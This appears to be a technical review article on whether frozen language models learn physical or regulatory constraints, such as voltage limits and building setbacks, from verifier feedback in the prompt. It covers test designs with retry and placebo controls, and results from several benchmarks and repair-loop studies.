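# Whether language models learn domain constraints from feedback in the prompt, without weight updates

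## What it means for a frozen model to learn a constraint

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by picking one small piece of text after another. The *weights* are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that determine this computation. During training, developers adjust the weights to improve the network's predictions on an enormous body of text, then adjust them further using examples of good answers and human preferences. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in service, and a model whose weights do not change while people use it is called a *frozen model*.

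Users still correct frozen models in the prompt. An engineer pastes a simulator's error message into the conversation, or a planning officer sends back a drawing with a note in the margin, and the next answer is often better. The improvement alone does not show whether the model has learned the constraint it violated, because it may have fixed only that answer and may violate the same constraint on the next task.

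### Weights, context and feedback

With the weights fixed, only the input can change what a model does. This input, called the *context*, is all the text the model reads before it answers, including earlier attempts and feedback. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation again with every request. A model that seems to remember earlier feedback is therefore reading it again in the context. The program can also insert earlier "assistant" messages that Claude never wrote.

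A *domain constraint* is a condition, set by physics or by a regulation, that every acceptable answer in a field must meet. A *verifier* is the program, simulator or person that checks a proposal against such conditions. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a verifier for electricity networks. This verifier returns a pass-or-fail flag and a list of residuals, one for each condition. A residual might measure the largest voltage excess, for example. A proposal passes only when every residual is within its tolerance.

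Whoever builds the system decides how much of that output reaches the model. If they forward only the flag, the model gets a *bare rejection*. If they forward the condition that failed, perhaps with its residual, the model gets a *named violation*. A *correction* gives the model the right output for the case that failed.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, describe the arrangement with a formula that carries over to any of these kinds of feedback. Let θ stand for the weights and π_θ for the model, understood as a probability distribution over answers. After t attempts, the model draws its next answer from

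π_θ(answer | task, C_t)

where C_0 contains no attempts, C_1 holds the first answer and the feedback on it, C_2 holds the first two answers with their feedback, and so on. The weights θ are the same throughout. If the third answer is reliably better than the first, over enough samples to rule out luck, the difference between C_2 and C_0 must be the cause. *In-context learning* is a change of this kind: a change in a frozen model's behaviour caused by what its context contains. Where the context holds past attempts and their numerical rewards, and the answers improve, the name is *in-context reinforcement learning*.

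Ordinary training works on the other symbol. One step of it reads

θ′ = θ + η ∇J(θ)

Here J(θ) is the average score that the model's answers earn, the gradient ∇J(θ) gives for each weight how fast that score would rise if the weight rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Further training of an existing model is called *fine-tuning*, and *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) uses the term "in-weight learning" for what such updates produce. The new weights θ′ affect every later answer to every user, even when the prompt doesn't contain the feedback, whereas a context C_t affects only the requests that contain it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, makes the same distinction between feedback at the time of use, which alters a single episode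 unless some memory extends it, and feedback in training, which alters all later interactions. Inside the network, the two routes are more alike than this suggests. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a context can act like a small temporary change to the weights, although the stored θ does not change.

In-context learning leaves a model's weights unchanged, but *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* argues that it fits the mathematical definition of learning and that a full account of it needs experiments. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) says that in-context learning occurs wherever earlier text helps a model predict or act on what comes later, so instructions and explanations count as well as worked examples. By that definition, a model that reads a rule and obeys it in the next line has learned in context.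 An engineer who wants compliance has no reason to object to so broad a definition, but it makes the word "learning" less informative. The paper also separates what a model learns, how the context conveys it, and how the model applies it afterwards, and notes that researchers often neglect application, which matters most to someone who must rely on a constraint.

### Two examples, and what a model may already hold

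Suppose an assistant built on a frozen model sets the output of the generators on a small electricity network. A *bus* is a junction where lines, generators and consumers meet, and engineers express its voltage as a fraction of the nominal value. The voltage at every bus must stay between 0.95 and 1.05. One generator is connected at the far end of a long line, and the voltage at the near end is 1.02. The assistant proposes an output of 10 megawatts for this generator. The simulator computes a voltage of about 1.07 at the far bus, so the proposal fails.

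Suppose an assistant draws site plans for houses in a town where buildings must stand at least 3 metres from the plot boundary. It puts a garage 1.8 metres from the eastern boundary. A program measures the drawing and rejects it.

The voltage failure follows from physics, and a model could in principle have foreseen it. If the generator supplies only active power (the kind that does work), the voltage at the far end is roughly

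V_far ≈ V_near + R × P / V_near

where R is the resistance of the line and P the power flowing back along it, both in the network's own units. Take R as 0.05 and count power in units of 10 megawatts. An output of 10 megawatts then gives 1.02 + 0.05/1.02, or about 1.07, and an output of 6 megawatts gives just under 1.05. Anyone with the line data can do this sum before the simulator runs.

A model that can derive a constraint may still violate it. Rojas and colleagues point out that training a model to predict text does not by itself enforce Kirchhoff's laws, the rules that currents and voltages in any circuit follow. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for the combined power figures of three electrical loads. It correctly gave an active power of 900 watts and an apparent power of 913.2 volt-amperes, but it gave a reactive power of 100 var when the correct value, calculated from the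 other two, is √(913.2² − 900²), or about 154.7 var. When the prompt also contained two solved examples, the model gave the correct value. A single illustrative problem is little evidence of how often examples help. But two short examples are very unlikely to have taught the model how the three power figures are related. More probably, they prompted it to use knowledge already in its weights.

The 3-metre setback, by contrast, can't be calculated, because a council chose the number, and the next town may have chosen 2. A model may guess correctly by picking a common figure. Otherwise someone has to tell it the figure, or it has to infer the figure from verdicts. If the verifier rejects plans at 1.8 and 2.5 metres and accepts one at 3.2, the limit is above 2.5 and no higher than 3.2, provided that the distance caused the rejections. A rejection without a reason doesn't establish that, since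 the roof might have been too high.

Real constraints often mix the two sorts, as the voltage example does. Physics determines the voltage that a given output produces, but people chose the band from 0.95 to 1.05, which is common enough that a model has probably seen it in training. In an illustrative grid code that Rojas and colleagues use, an operator must curtail local generation once the voltage has stayed above 1.05 for more than 60 seconds, a time limit that appears in no power flow equation. They recommend retrieving such text and placing it in the context instead of relying on the model to recall it. When a model does better on a physical constraint after feedback, the feedback may only have helped it recall what it had already learned, but when it starts to respect an arbitrary local number that it previously violated, the number most likely came from the context.

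### Repair, transfer and persistence

Someone who reports that a model "learned" the 3-metre rule may mean any of three things, and each has its own evidence.

*Repair* means fixing the rejected answer to the present problem. It has happened when the simulator accepts the revised generator settings for the same network, or when the garage on the same plot now stands 3 metres from the fence. Repair may be all that anyone needs in a one-off job, but it is weak evidence that the assistant has learned the rule. An assistant that reads "1.2 metres too close" can move the garage 1.2 metres and then put a shed 1 metre from the fence on the neighbouring plot.

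*Transfer* means respecting the constraint on new problems that received no feedback. A test for it keeps the first episode in the context, gives the model a different plot, and checks the first drawing before any verifier has commented on it. The model might have cleared 3 metres anyway, so the test also needs a run on the same plot without the earlier episode. Zhang and Lin (2026) show why this comparison matters in *After the Fix*. They gave a frozen model new tasks alongside the record of an earlier failed task, taken either before or after its repair. In one set of workflow tasks, 46 of 100 new tasks went from failure to success when the full record of the repaired episode replaced that of the failed one. But the model had solved 22 of those 46 with no record at all, so in those cases the repaired record only undid harm caused by the failed one.

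A model should also transfer a constraint only to the cases it covers. In one financial task that Zhang and Lin describe, the new request specified mid-year discounting, while the notes in the context presented full-year discounting as something the user had approved on an earlier job. The model calculated both versions but reported the full-year one, wrongly carrying over a choice from the old job. In the site-plan example, the assistant should apply the 3-metre figure to every plot in the same town, but not in a town with a different figure, and it should not carry over the garage's position on the eastern side to other plots.

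Models often learn to fix a failed task without getting better at new ones. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in agents, which are programs that let a language model act through tools over many steps. The weights stayed frozen while the agents saved lessons from their failures outside the model. Across ten models and four simulated environments, the lessons helped with some of the tasks that had produced them but rarely brought lasting gains on unseen ones. The test was hard because the main experiments hid the verifier's output, so the agents had to work out what had gone wrong. An officer who writes "3 metres, local rule" in the margin gives the model much more information. Even so, the results show that repairing a failure does not prove that the lesson will transfer to new tasks.

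*Persistence* means still respecting the constraint after the original conversation has ended or been shortened. The test is to open a new session the following week, without the old transcript, and check whether the first plan keeps the required distance. Without the feedback, the context is C_0 again, and π_θ(answer | task, C_0) is the same distribution that produced the garage at 1.8 metres. A frozen model on its own therefore cannot retain anything it picked up from feedback. *SEA-Eval* (2026) calls this "episodic amnesia", because agents start afresh at every task boundary. Anthropic offers, in beta, threads that store a conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

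When a correction does survive, something outside the model has brought it back, usually an *external memory*, which stores notes on past episodes and returns them to the context. Persistence is therefore a property of the whole system, and a test of the model alone will miss it. Persistence is also independent of transfer. A stored note to move the garage on plot 14 by 1.2 metres will persist for years but help with no other plot. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) is a boundary case. It leaves the base model frozen but trains each lesson into an adapter, a small set of added weights. A router then picks an adapter by comparing the new task's description with those of earlier tasks. This counts as fine-tuning because the weights in use change.

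### Origins

Interest in steering a fixed model through text alone grew after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as fitted into a context of 2,048 tokens (word-pieces), and no weights changed. The paper used the term "in-context learning" and deliberately left open whether the model learned a new task from the prompt or recognised a pattern from training. People had supplied the correct answers in those examples; feedback on a model's own attempts became prominent in 2023. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafted an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, with all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. GPT-4's score at writing a sentence that covers a long list of given concepts rose from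 15 to 45 per cent, but its score in mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1, because models seldom spotted their own mathematical errors. The gains in mathematics passed 5 points when an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) turned a failure signal into a written reflection, kept the latest few reflections in a small memory, and let the agent try again. Over repeated trials the agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. Both papers measured how well a model repaired its earlier attempts, since *Self-Refine* revised one answer at a time and *Reflexion* had the agent retry the same tasks it had failed.

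## How to test whether a constraint has been learned

To test whether a model applies a constraint to new problems and doesn't just correct the answers that received feedback, a tester holds some problems out of the feedback and then rules out other reasons why violations might have fallen.

### The procedure

Before the first run, the tester splits the problems into a feedback set and a held-out set. The site-plan assistant might have ten plots in the feedback set and several hundred in the held-out set, all in the same town. The test then has four steps.

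1. Run the held-out problems with no feedback in the context and count the violations.
2. Give feedback on the feedback set only, and save the transcript.
3. Run the held-out problems again, starting each from a fresh copy of that transcript, and score each answer before any verifier has commented on it.
4. Remove the transcript and run the held-out problems once more.

Using a fresh copy of the conversation for each held-out problem prevents work on one from affecting another. If the assistant draws several held-out plots in one conversation, it can copy from its earlier drawings, and any verdict included by accident gives it more feedback.

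The last step, removing the feedback from the prompt, checks the experiment, because a frozen model should then return to its original violation rate. If violations stay low, something else must have lowered them. The provider may have replaced the model without changing its name, or a memory tool may have kept notes. To measure persistence, a tester leaves the memory tool on and runs the last step in a new session.

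Some held-out problems should be ones the rule doesn't cover, such as plots in the next town, where the setback is 2 metres. Otherwise an assistant that places every building far from every boundary would get a perfect score. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that saw one gem fusion fail and then ruled out combinations it had never tried.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for improvement after feedback is that the model had more tries. Its output varies between attempts, so it may eventually produce a compliant plan even if it ignores every comment. The control is to give the model the same number of fresh attempts at the original prompt, with no mention of earlier failures. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested a programming model with 1.5 billion weights on 378 tasks. It solved 56.6 per cent at the first attempt, 68.8 per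 cent with up to eight retries and real test results after each failure, and 74.9 per cent with up to eight fresh attempts and no feedback. Without the control, the 12.2-point gain from retries would have appeared to come from feedback.

That model was very small, and the two methods tied in a model with 7 billion weights. In larger models, feedback often helps, but much of the gain still comes from retrying. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, let models with up to 120 billion weights make ten attempts at olympiad mathematics. Accuracy rose by 20.7 points when the models revised their own work unaided and by 36.9 points when each had comments from its best available teacher model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six frontier models resubmit answers on five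 benchmarks. In one condition the models were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other they were told only that it had been saved. Resubmitting raised scores on all five benchmarks. Knowing whether answers were correct made the most difference on one test of expert knowledge and one of software engineering.

Giving two methods the same number of attempts does not equalize their token use, because a prompt that includes earlier failures is long. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, a study of formal mathematics, Li and Li (2026) found that a repair attempt by one model used about 9,100 input tokens on average, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. They therefore compared the two methods at equal token budgets as well as at equal attempts, and repair had no advantage in either comparison.

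An assistant may also improve because a context full of plans and officers' notes makes it more careful or shows it the expected format, whatever the notes contain. To test for this, the experimenter supplies the same amount of feedback with the wrong content. Li and Li did so with error messages from Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They showed Qwen3.6-27B, a frozen model, its own failed proofs of 167 difficult theorems and gave it four tries at each. It solved 40 when the failed proof came with the correct error message, 26 when the message came from another theorem, and 18 when there was no message. The model evidently used the content of the messages. Yet it solved 45 when it tried again without seeing the failed proof or any message, so feedback can contain usable information and still help no more than starting over. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, gained nothing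 from the correct messages.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses a stricter placebo. It keeps the template, number of rounds, history length and number of reported faults the same, but randomly reassigns the faults to the wrong inputs. For numerical rewards, the experimenter can likewise replace true scores with false ones.

Shuffling may not work as a placebo when one rule covers every problem. If each of the ten notes mentions the 3-metre setback, the model can still learn the rule after the notes are moved between plots. The placebo should then be notes of the same form and length on a different matter, such as roof heights.

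Prior knowledge is harder to exclude, since 3 metres is a common setback. A tester can avoid this problem with an arbitrary or counter-intuitive rule, such as a setback of 3.7 metres in an invented town. A tester can't change the laws of physics, but can change the values in the simulator. If the tester secretly raises the line resistance in the voltage example from 0.05 to 0.08, the most the far generator can supply falls from about 6 megawatts to about 3.8. A model that relies on the formula and the published line data will still propose about 6 megawatts, and only one that uses the simulator's rejections will go lower.

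The last alternative to rule out is that the assistant has memorised cases instead of learning the rule. With ten corrected plots in its context, it could copy the most similar one. *Learning on the Job* (2026) raises this objection to its own test, in which a frozen agent meets each task four times and might merely be storing answers. Testers can expose copying by changing the layout or the threshold. If the tester announces that the setback is now 4 metres instead of 3, an assistant that has learned the rule will move its buildings another metre inwards, while one that copies positions will leave them where they were.

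### A worked example

In this invented example, a town requires a 3-metre setback. The tester uses ten rectangular plots for feedback and holds out 400 others, half of them similar rectangles and half corner plots or wedges. The assistant makes one drawing for each held-out plot before any feedback, and 60 per cent of the drawings violate the setback. After an officer has commented on the ten feedback plots, 20 per cent do.

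But the second figure comes from the production system, which makes up to three drawings per plot and silently keeps the first that passes. If every drawing had an independent 60 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail with probability 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Retries alone could then account for the whole fall, without any learning. Real plots differ in difficulty, and for some, almost every drawing fails. The true failure rate with three drawings will therefore be higher than 22 per cent, and the tester has to measure it.

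| Notes in the context | Drawings per plot | Plots still in violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| None | up to 3 | 45% |
| Roof heights, same ten plots | up to 3 | 40% |
| Setbacks, same ten plots | up to 3 | 20% |
| None, after removing the setback notes | up to 3 | 45% |

Extra drawings account for 15 of the 40 points, exposure to marked-up plans for 5, and the content of the notes for the remaining 20. This split would change somewhat if the tester added the three in a different order, because extra drawings help less when violations are already rare. The comparison between roof notes and setback notes is the one to report, since only the content differs.

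A test on matched plots shows whether a 20-point gain could be luck. Suppose that, of 400 plots tested with both sets of notes, 100 pass only with the setback notes and 20 pass only with the roof notes. The net gain is 80 plots, or 20 points. McNemar's test, which Verma also used, gives the probability that a fair coin would divide those 120 plots at least this unevenly. That probability is close to zero, and the 95 per cent margin on the gain is about 5 points either way.

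Next the tester separates the two kinds of plot. With roof notes, 40 per cent of each kind violate the setback. With setback notes, the rate is 14 per cent on rectangles and 26 per cent on the unfamiliar shapes. The unfamiliar shapes therefore improve by 14 points, even though copying a layout would not help there. To check for prior knowledge, the tester repeats the experiment on the unfamiliar shapes with the invented 3.7-metre rule. Violations fall from 52 per cent with roof notes to 40 per cent with setback notes. This 12-point improvement is close enough to 14 to suggest that recall contributed little. About a third of the original 40-point fall is therefore learning that carries over to new layouts.

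### ICLWorld

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) combines several of these controls in one benchmark. Of its 160 tasks, 110 take place in web applications or on a desktop, and 50 involve a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules. In one task, the agent rewrites customers' notification drafts. Version A requires a lowercase first letter followed by capitals, version B requires the reverse, and version C requires a capital at the start of every word. An agent that follows habit can satisfy at most one version.

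The context conveys the rule as a written description or as a video of a person applying it. A program then checks the final state of the application or the table. The main experiment used version C throughout and gave these success rates:

| Model | Computer, text | Computer, video | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
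| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

These successes came from the context. When Liu and colleagues gave three of the models the goal without the rule on a subset of 54 tasks, the models succeeded on 2.7 to 8.1 per cent of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky guesses. For example, a model chose the conversation with the most unread messages, which happened to be the one the rule required. Adding the rule as text raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the same computer tasks from 5.4 to 67.6 per cent.

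A model's score can also depend heavily on which of the three rule versions is used. With video, GPT-6 Astra solved 28 of the 37 computer tasks in the subset under version C, but only 18 under each of versions A and B. It solved 14 under all three. It could have solved at most 18 under all three, so the drop from 28 to 14 is mostly due to A and B being harder, rather than to inconsistency. Version C was the easiest for GPT-6 Astra on these tasks but the hardest for GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the gaps between models in the main results would probably be narrower under another version.

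To check whether models were just copying the demonstration, Liu and colleagues tested them on the exact situation in the video and on a new instance of the same task. Across 13 computer tasks, the success rate of the four weaker models fell from 84.6 to 46.2 per cent when the instance changed. The two strongest models fell only from 100 to about 88 per cent, and on a larger set of tasks they maintained their success rate when the task moved to an application with a different layout. If the models had been tested only on the demonstrated case, the weaker ones would have seemed almost as good as the strong ones.

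Before each run the agent also answered a multiple-choice question about the rule, in a separate branch of the conversation so that the answer could not influence the run. Across the three versions, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3 per cent of the computer questions correctly and succeeded on 57.7 per cent of the runs. With the robot, it answered 98.0 per cent of the questions correctly and succeeded on 19.6 per cent of the runs. Recognising a rule among several options is easier than stating it unaided, so these answers may overstate what the agent understood. Many failures were also unrelated to the rule. In one run GPT-6 Astra picked the correct first block, could not get it to settle in its cell, and gave up. A test of compliance should therefore count violations separately from unfinished work.

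ICLWorld tests learning from descriptions and demonstrations, and its agents never have to infer a rule from rejections. A tester could keep its tasks and replace the demonstration with a few rejected attempts.

### Rules that models know and still break

If an assistant still puts garages too close to the boundary after ten notes, it may not have learned the rule, or it may know the rule but fail to apply it. Benchmarks that state every constraint in the prompt show how common the second failure is.

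*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in February 2026 on 200 planning problems from business operations, such as scheduling shifts and routing vehicles. The models had no solver and received no feedback. GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every constraint on 65.0 per cent of the problems, and the others ranged from 44.5 to 64.0 per cent. Plans that met every constraint reached on average 89 to 96 per cent of the best possible value, depending on the model, so the models had more trouble meeting the constraints than finding a high-value plan.

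The violations varied by task. In project planning, the models routinely gave tasks less time than the prompt said they needed, which looks like a misreading of the rule. In vehicle routing, they built workable routes but missed delivery times stated in the prompt. When choosing sites for facilities, they often exceeded the budget, sometimes only slightly. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) likewise found allocations that resembled the optimal solution but were invalid because they slightly exceeded a budget. Feedback that repeats the rule is unlikely to correct such arithmetic errors.

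*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested thirteen models in August 2026 on 1,132 scheduling problems. GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule for 55.9 per cent, and the average across models was 15.2 per cent. These scores don't show that models got worse after February, because many of the problems were far larger, with hundreds of constraints each, and the models had to output only the finished schedule. GPT-5.5 solved all 123 of the medium and hard job-shop problems, in which jobs need the same machines, but only 4 per cent of the hardest project schedules in one family. Neither benchmark includes Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models. Sharma and Sharma also found that reordering the constraints changed which ones some models broke, so a tester should keep the wording and order of the constraints the same in every condition.

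A combined score can hide failure on the constraint that matters. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models could set generator outputs and bus voltages for electricity networks at the lowest cost. The models were small by current standards, with 8 to 32 billion weights, and passed about 55 to 60 per cent of all constraint checks. They kept nearly every generator output and voltage within its limits, but before any fine-tuning they satisfied the power-flow equations at no more than 12 per cent of buses. Those equations made up about 40 per cent of the checks, so a model that respected every limit but satisfied none of the equations would still score about 60 per cent.

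That study checked the voltages the models wrote down, so a model could write 1.00 for every bus and pass, even if its generator settings would produce quite different voltages. A verifier should compute the voltage from the settings, as the simulator in the earlier example does. Bernier and colleagues also tried a prompt that explained more of the physics and stressed the constraints. In three of four comparisons the overall score moved by less than one point, and in the fourth it rose from 54.7 to 60.4 per cent.

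To find out whether the assistant doesn't know a rule or knows it but fails to apply it, the tester adds a run in which the prompt states the rule and contains no feedback. Suppose that in the setback example 12 per cent of the plots still violate the 3-metre rule in this run. The rate with roof notes was 40 per cent, so stating the rule lowers it by 28 points. The officer's setback notes lowered it by 20 points, or about 71 per cent of that reduction. Better notes might remove the other 8 points. The last 12 per cent of plots need something else, such as a program that measures each drawing before it leaves the office.

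## Repairing one answer under repeated feedback

To make a frozen model comply with constraints, most systems check its answer, send back any violations and ask for another answer. This works well for some models and constraints and badly for others, even when the feedback is entirely correct.

### The loop

1. The model reads the task and proposes an answer.
2. The verifier checks the answer and lists the violations it finds.
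3. If the list is empty, the program that runs the loop stops and returns the answer.
4. If the model has used up its allowed revisions, the program stops and reports a failure.
5. Otherwise the program adds the answer and the list to the context, asks for a revision and goes back to step 2.

In the voltage example, the simulator reports 1.07 at the far bus, above the limit of 1.05. The near end is at 1.02, so 10 megawatts raised the voltage by about 0.049, and the limit allows a rise of only 0.03. The rise is proportional to the output, so the largest allowed output is 10 × 0.03/0.049, or about 6.1 megawatts. A model that does this calculation and proposes 6 megawatts passes after one revision, without being given the line's resistance.

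*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) applies the loop to building regulations. One program analyses the proposed structure and another checks the results against the code. For each violation, the repair prompt gives the type, the actual value, the limit and the excess. The loop repeats until no violation remains or the model has had ten rounds. A second loop, for improving the quality of the design, starts only after the first ends.

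### Exact feedback on written text

When a loop fails, the feedback may have been wrong or incomplete, or the model may have used it badly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out bad feedback by using verifiers that report every remaining violation after each draft. The same rules decide whether the final draft passes. The constraints are on features of text that a program can check without error, such as word count.

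One family of tasks requires an exact word count, between 10 and 500, and a few given phrases. A lexical family requires particular words, often at set positions. A compositional family fixes the number of sentences and either forbids certain words or limits the length of each sentence. Each family has 480 cases. Nineteen models wrote a first draft for each case and could revise it up to eight times. For seven of these models, the table shows the percentage of cases in which a draft met every constraint.

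| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
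| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two best models repaired almost everything. Among the others, size predicted performance poorly. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many weights.

Jiang and colleagues did not run a control with fresh attempts, but a calculation partly replaces it for the exact-length tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine independent drafts per case, each as likely to pass as its first draft, at most 1 − 0.948⁹, or about 38 per cent, of the cases would have had a passing draft. The model reached 99.6 per cent, so most of the gain must have come from revising. The calculation cannot show this for the other two families, where 71.9 and 96.5 per cent of the model's first drafts already passed.

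How much extra revisions helped depended on the task. On exact length, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 41.1 per cent after four revisions to 70.1 per cent after eight, while most scores on the lexical tasks had flattened by then. Jiang and colleagues also continued 144 selected failures from six of the smaller models for up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of context.

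#### The same draft, different revisers

Models of similar size differ greatly in their ability to revise, and the quality of their first drafts does not explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving pairs of models identical first drafts for 240 exact-length cases. When both started from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 85.4 per cent of cases and GLM-4 9B on 8.3 per cent. Across six such comparisons with three other models, Llama's lead ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points.

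The conversation's format also affects repair. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 79.0 per cent of the exact-length cases with its own chat format, but on only 47.7 per cent with plain text. A builder who gets poor repairs may want to check the formatting before blaming the model.

#### From a request to an edit

Word counts make it possible to compare what the feedback asked for with what the model did. Let d be the number of words in the draft minus the target, and a the change that the model makes to the word count. The next error is

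d′ = d + a

so a perfect correction has a = −d. Jiang and colleagues kept each draft fixed and changed only the target, requesting additions and deletions of 1 to 50 words. They plotted the median change against the request for ten models, first on 24 texts and then on 48 others. Each model's curve had much the same shape on both sets, so these are stable habits of the model.

Llama 3.1 8B moved the word count in the right direction on 90.1 per cent of the requests in the second set. Qwen3 8B did so on 47.4 per cent and left the word count unchanged on 49.8 per cent. Qwen3 models did not get steadily closer to the perfect line as their size increased. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words when the draft was too long and added too few when it was too short.

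A simple classifier could tell whether the draft was too long or too short 88.0 per cent of the time from the internal activity of Qwen3 8B just before it began to write. The network therefore had information about the error, but the revision often did not reflect it.

#### Going back to failed drafts

The model repeated an earlier draft character for character at least once in 84.8 per cent of failed runs on exact length, 78.7 per cent on lexical tasks and 90.2 per cent on compositional tasks. More than half of all failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row.

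Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, repetition also predicted less success in the remaining rounds. The odds of success were about 95 per cent lower at the top of the repetition scale than with no repetition, after adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other differences. This is a correlation, and harder cases may cause both the repetition and the failure.

One remedy for repeated drafts is to delete the earlier drafts and show the model only the task, its current draft and the current report. Jiang and colleagues tried this after a draft had recurred and compared it with continuing from the full history. For Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the history raised the share of runs whose next draft was new by 42.2 percentage points, but final success rose only from 10.8 to 21.7 per cent. For GLM-4 9B, the share rose by 49.2 points and final success rose from 3.3 to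 8.3 per cent. On the other two model families, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common. A repeated draft is a better reason to stop and change the method than the number of rounds used, because another identical request will seldom help.

### A physics engine as verifier

In physical design, unlike in meeting a word count, the model usually cannot see the result of a change without calculating it. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, built a loop called PHACT in which the model proposes a design and ordinary code applies the governing equations. When a design fails, the code returns the law the design broke, the required value and the design's actual value. The loop ends when the code certifies the design, when the model reports that the goal is impossible after different attempts have failed for the same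 physical reason, or when the system returns "unknown" because the goal lies outside what the code can calculate.

The test set had ten feasible goals in each of five fields: drone rotors, DNA strands, pairs of orbiting black holes, electrical filters and drug nanoparticles. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, set to always pick the most probable next token. Without the engine, it produced a valid design for 26 of the 50 goals. With the engine, it reached a certified design for 44, usually after one or two checks. Of the six failures, two were technical timeouts, three occurred when the model received a rejection and then stopped without a verdict, and one occurred when it wrongly reported that the goal was impossible.

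An older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, also started at 52 per cent but reached only 66 per cent (33 of 50) with the engine. It often restated the corrected value in its prose without submitting a revised design. A program that detects an unanswered rejection and prompts the model to resubmit might recover many of these cases, but Vyas and Stoev did not build one.

They also compared three forms of feedback, keeping the model, goals and physics the same. The first gave only the size of the violation. The second gave a corrected value calculated from a formula. The third identified the input responsible for the failure, its correction, and the chain of quantities linking it to the result. The table shows the average number of iterations before the engine certified a design.

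| Task | Size of violation | Corrected value | Correction traced to its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical filter | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Drug nanoparticle | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| DNA strand with two linked constraints | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.70 |

Only the DNA task clearly benefited from feedback. Its two constraints depend on the same inputs, so the model cannot satisfy them one at a time, and no formula calculates the design from the target. The other two tasks were poor tests of feedback because an average of 1.00 means that every first proposal passed, leaving nothing for feedback to improve. Vyas and Stoev give no margin of error for these averages, so the fall from 2.50 to 1.70 is only suggestive, and it comes from one task.

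### How much extra attempts explain

The comparison gave the unaided model one answer and the loop several, so the rise from 26 to 44 valid designs does not measure what the feedback achieved. Vyas and Stoev ran two other baselines. One allowed the unaided model to answer "impossible". The other was a small solver with no language model, which hit all 14 filter and black-hole targets they tried because a formula gives the answer directly. Neither baseline gave the model as many fresh attempts as the loop and let the engine pick a valid one.

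That omission could matter a lot. If each attempt had an independent 52 per cent chance of passing, three attempts would succeed on 89 per cent of the goals, about the same as the loop's 88 per cent. The true figure for three attempts would be lower, as in the site-plan example. Some of the gain may also come from making the model submit a complete design to a tool. Where the median number of checks was one, at least half the certified designs passed before the engine had rejected anything.

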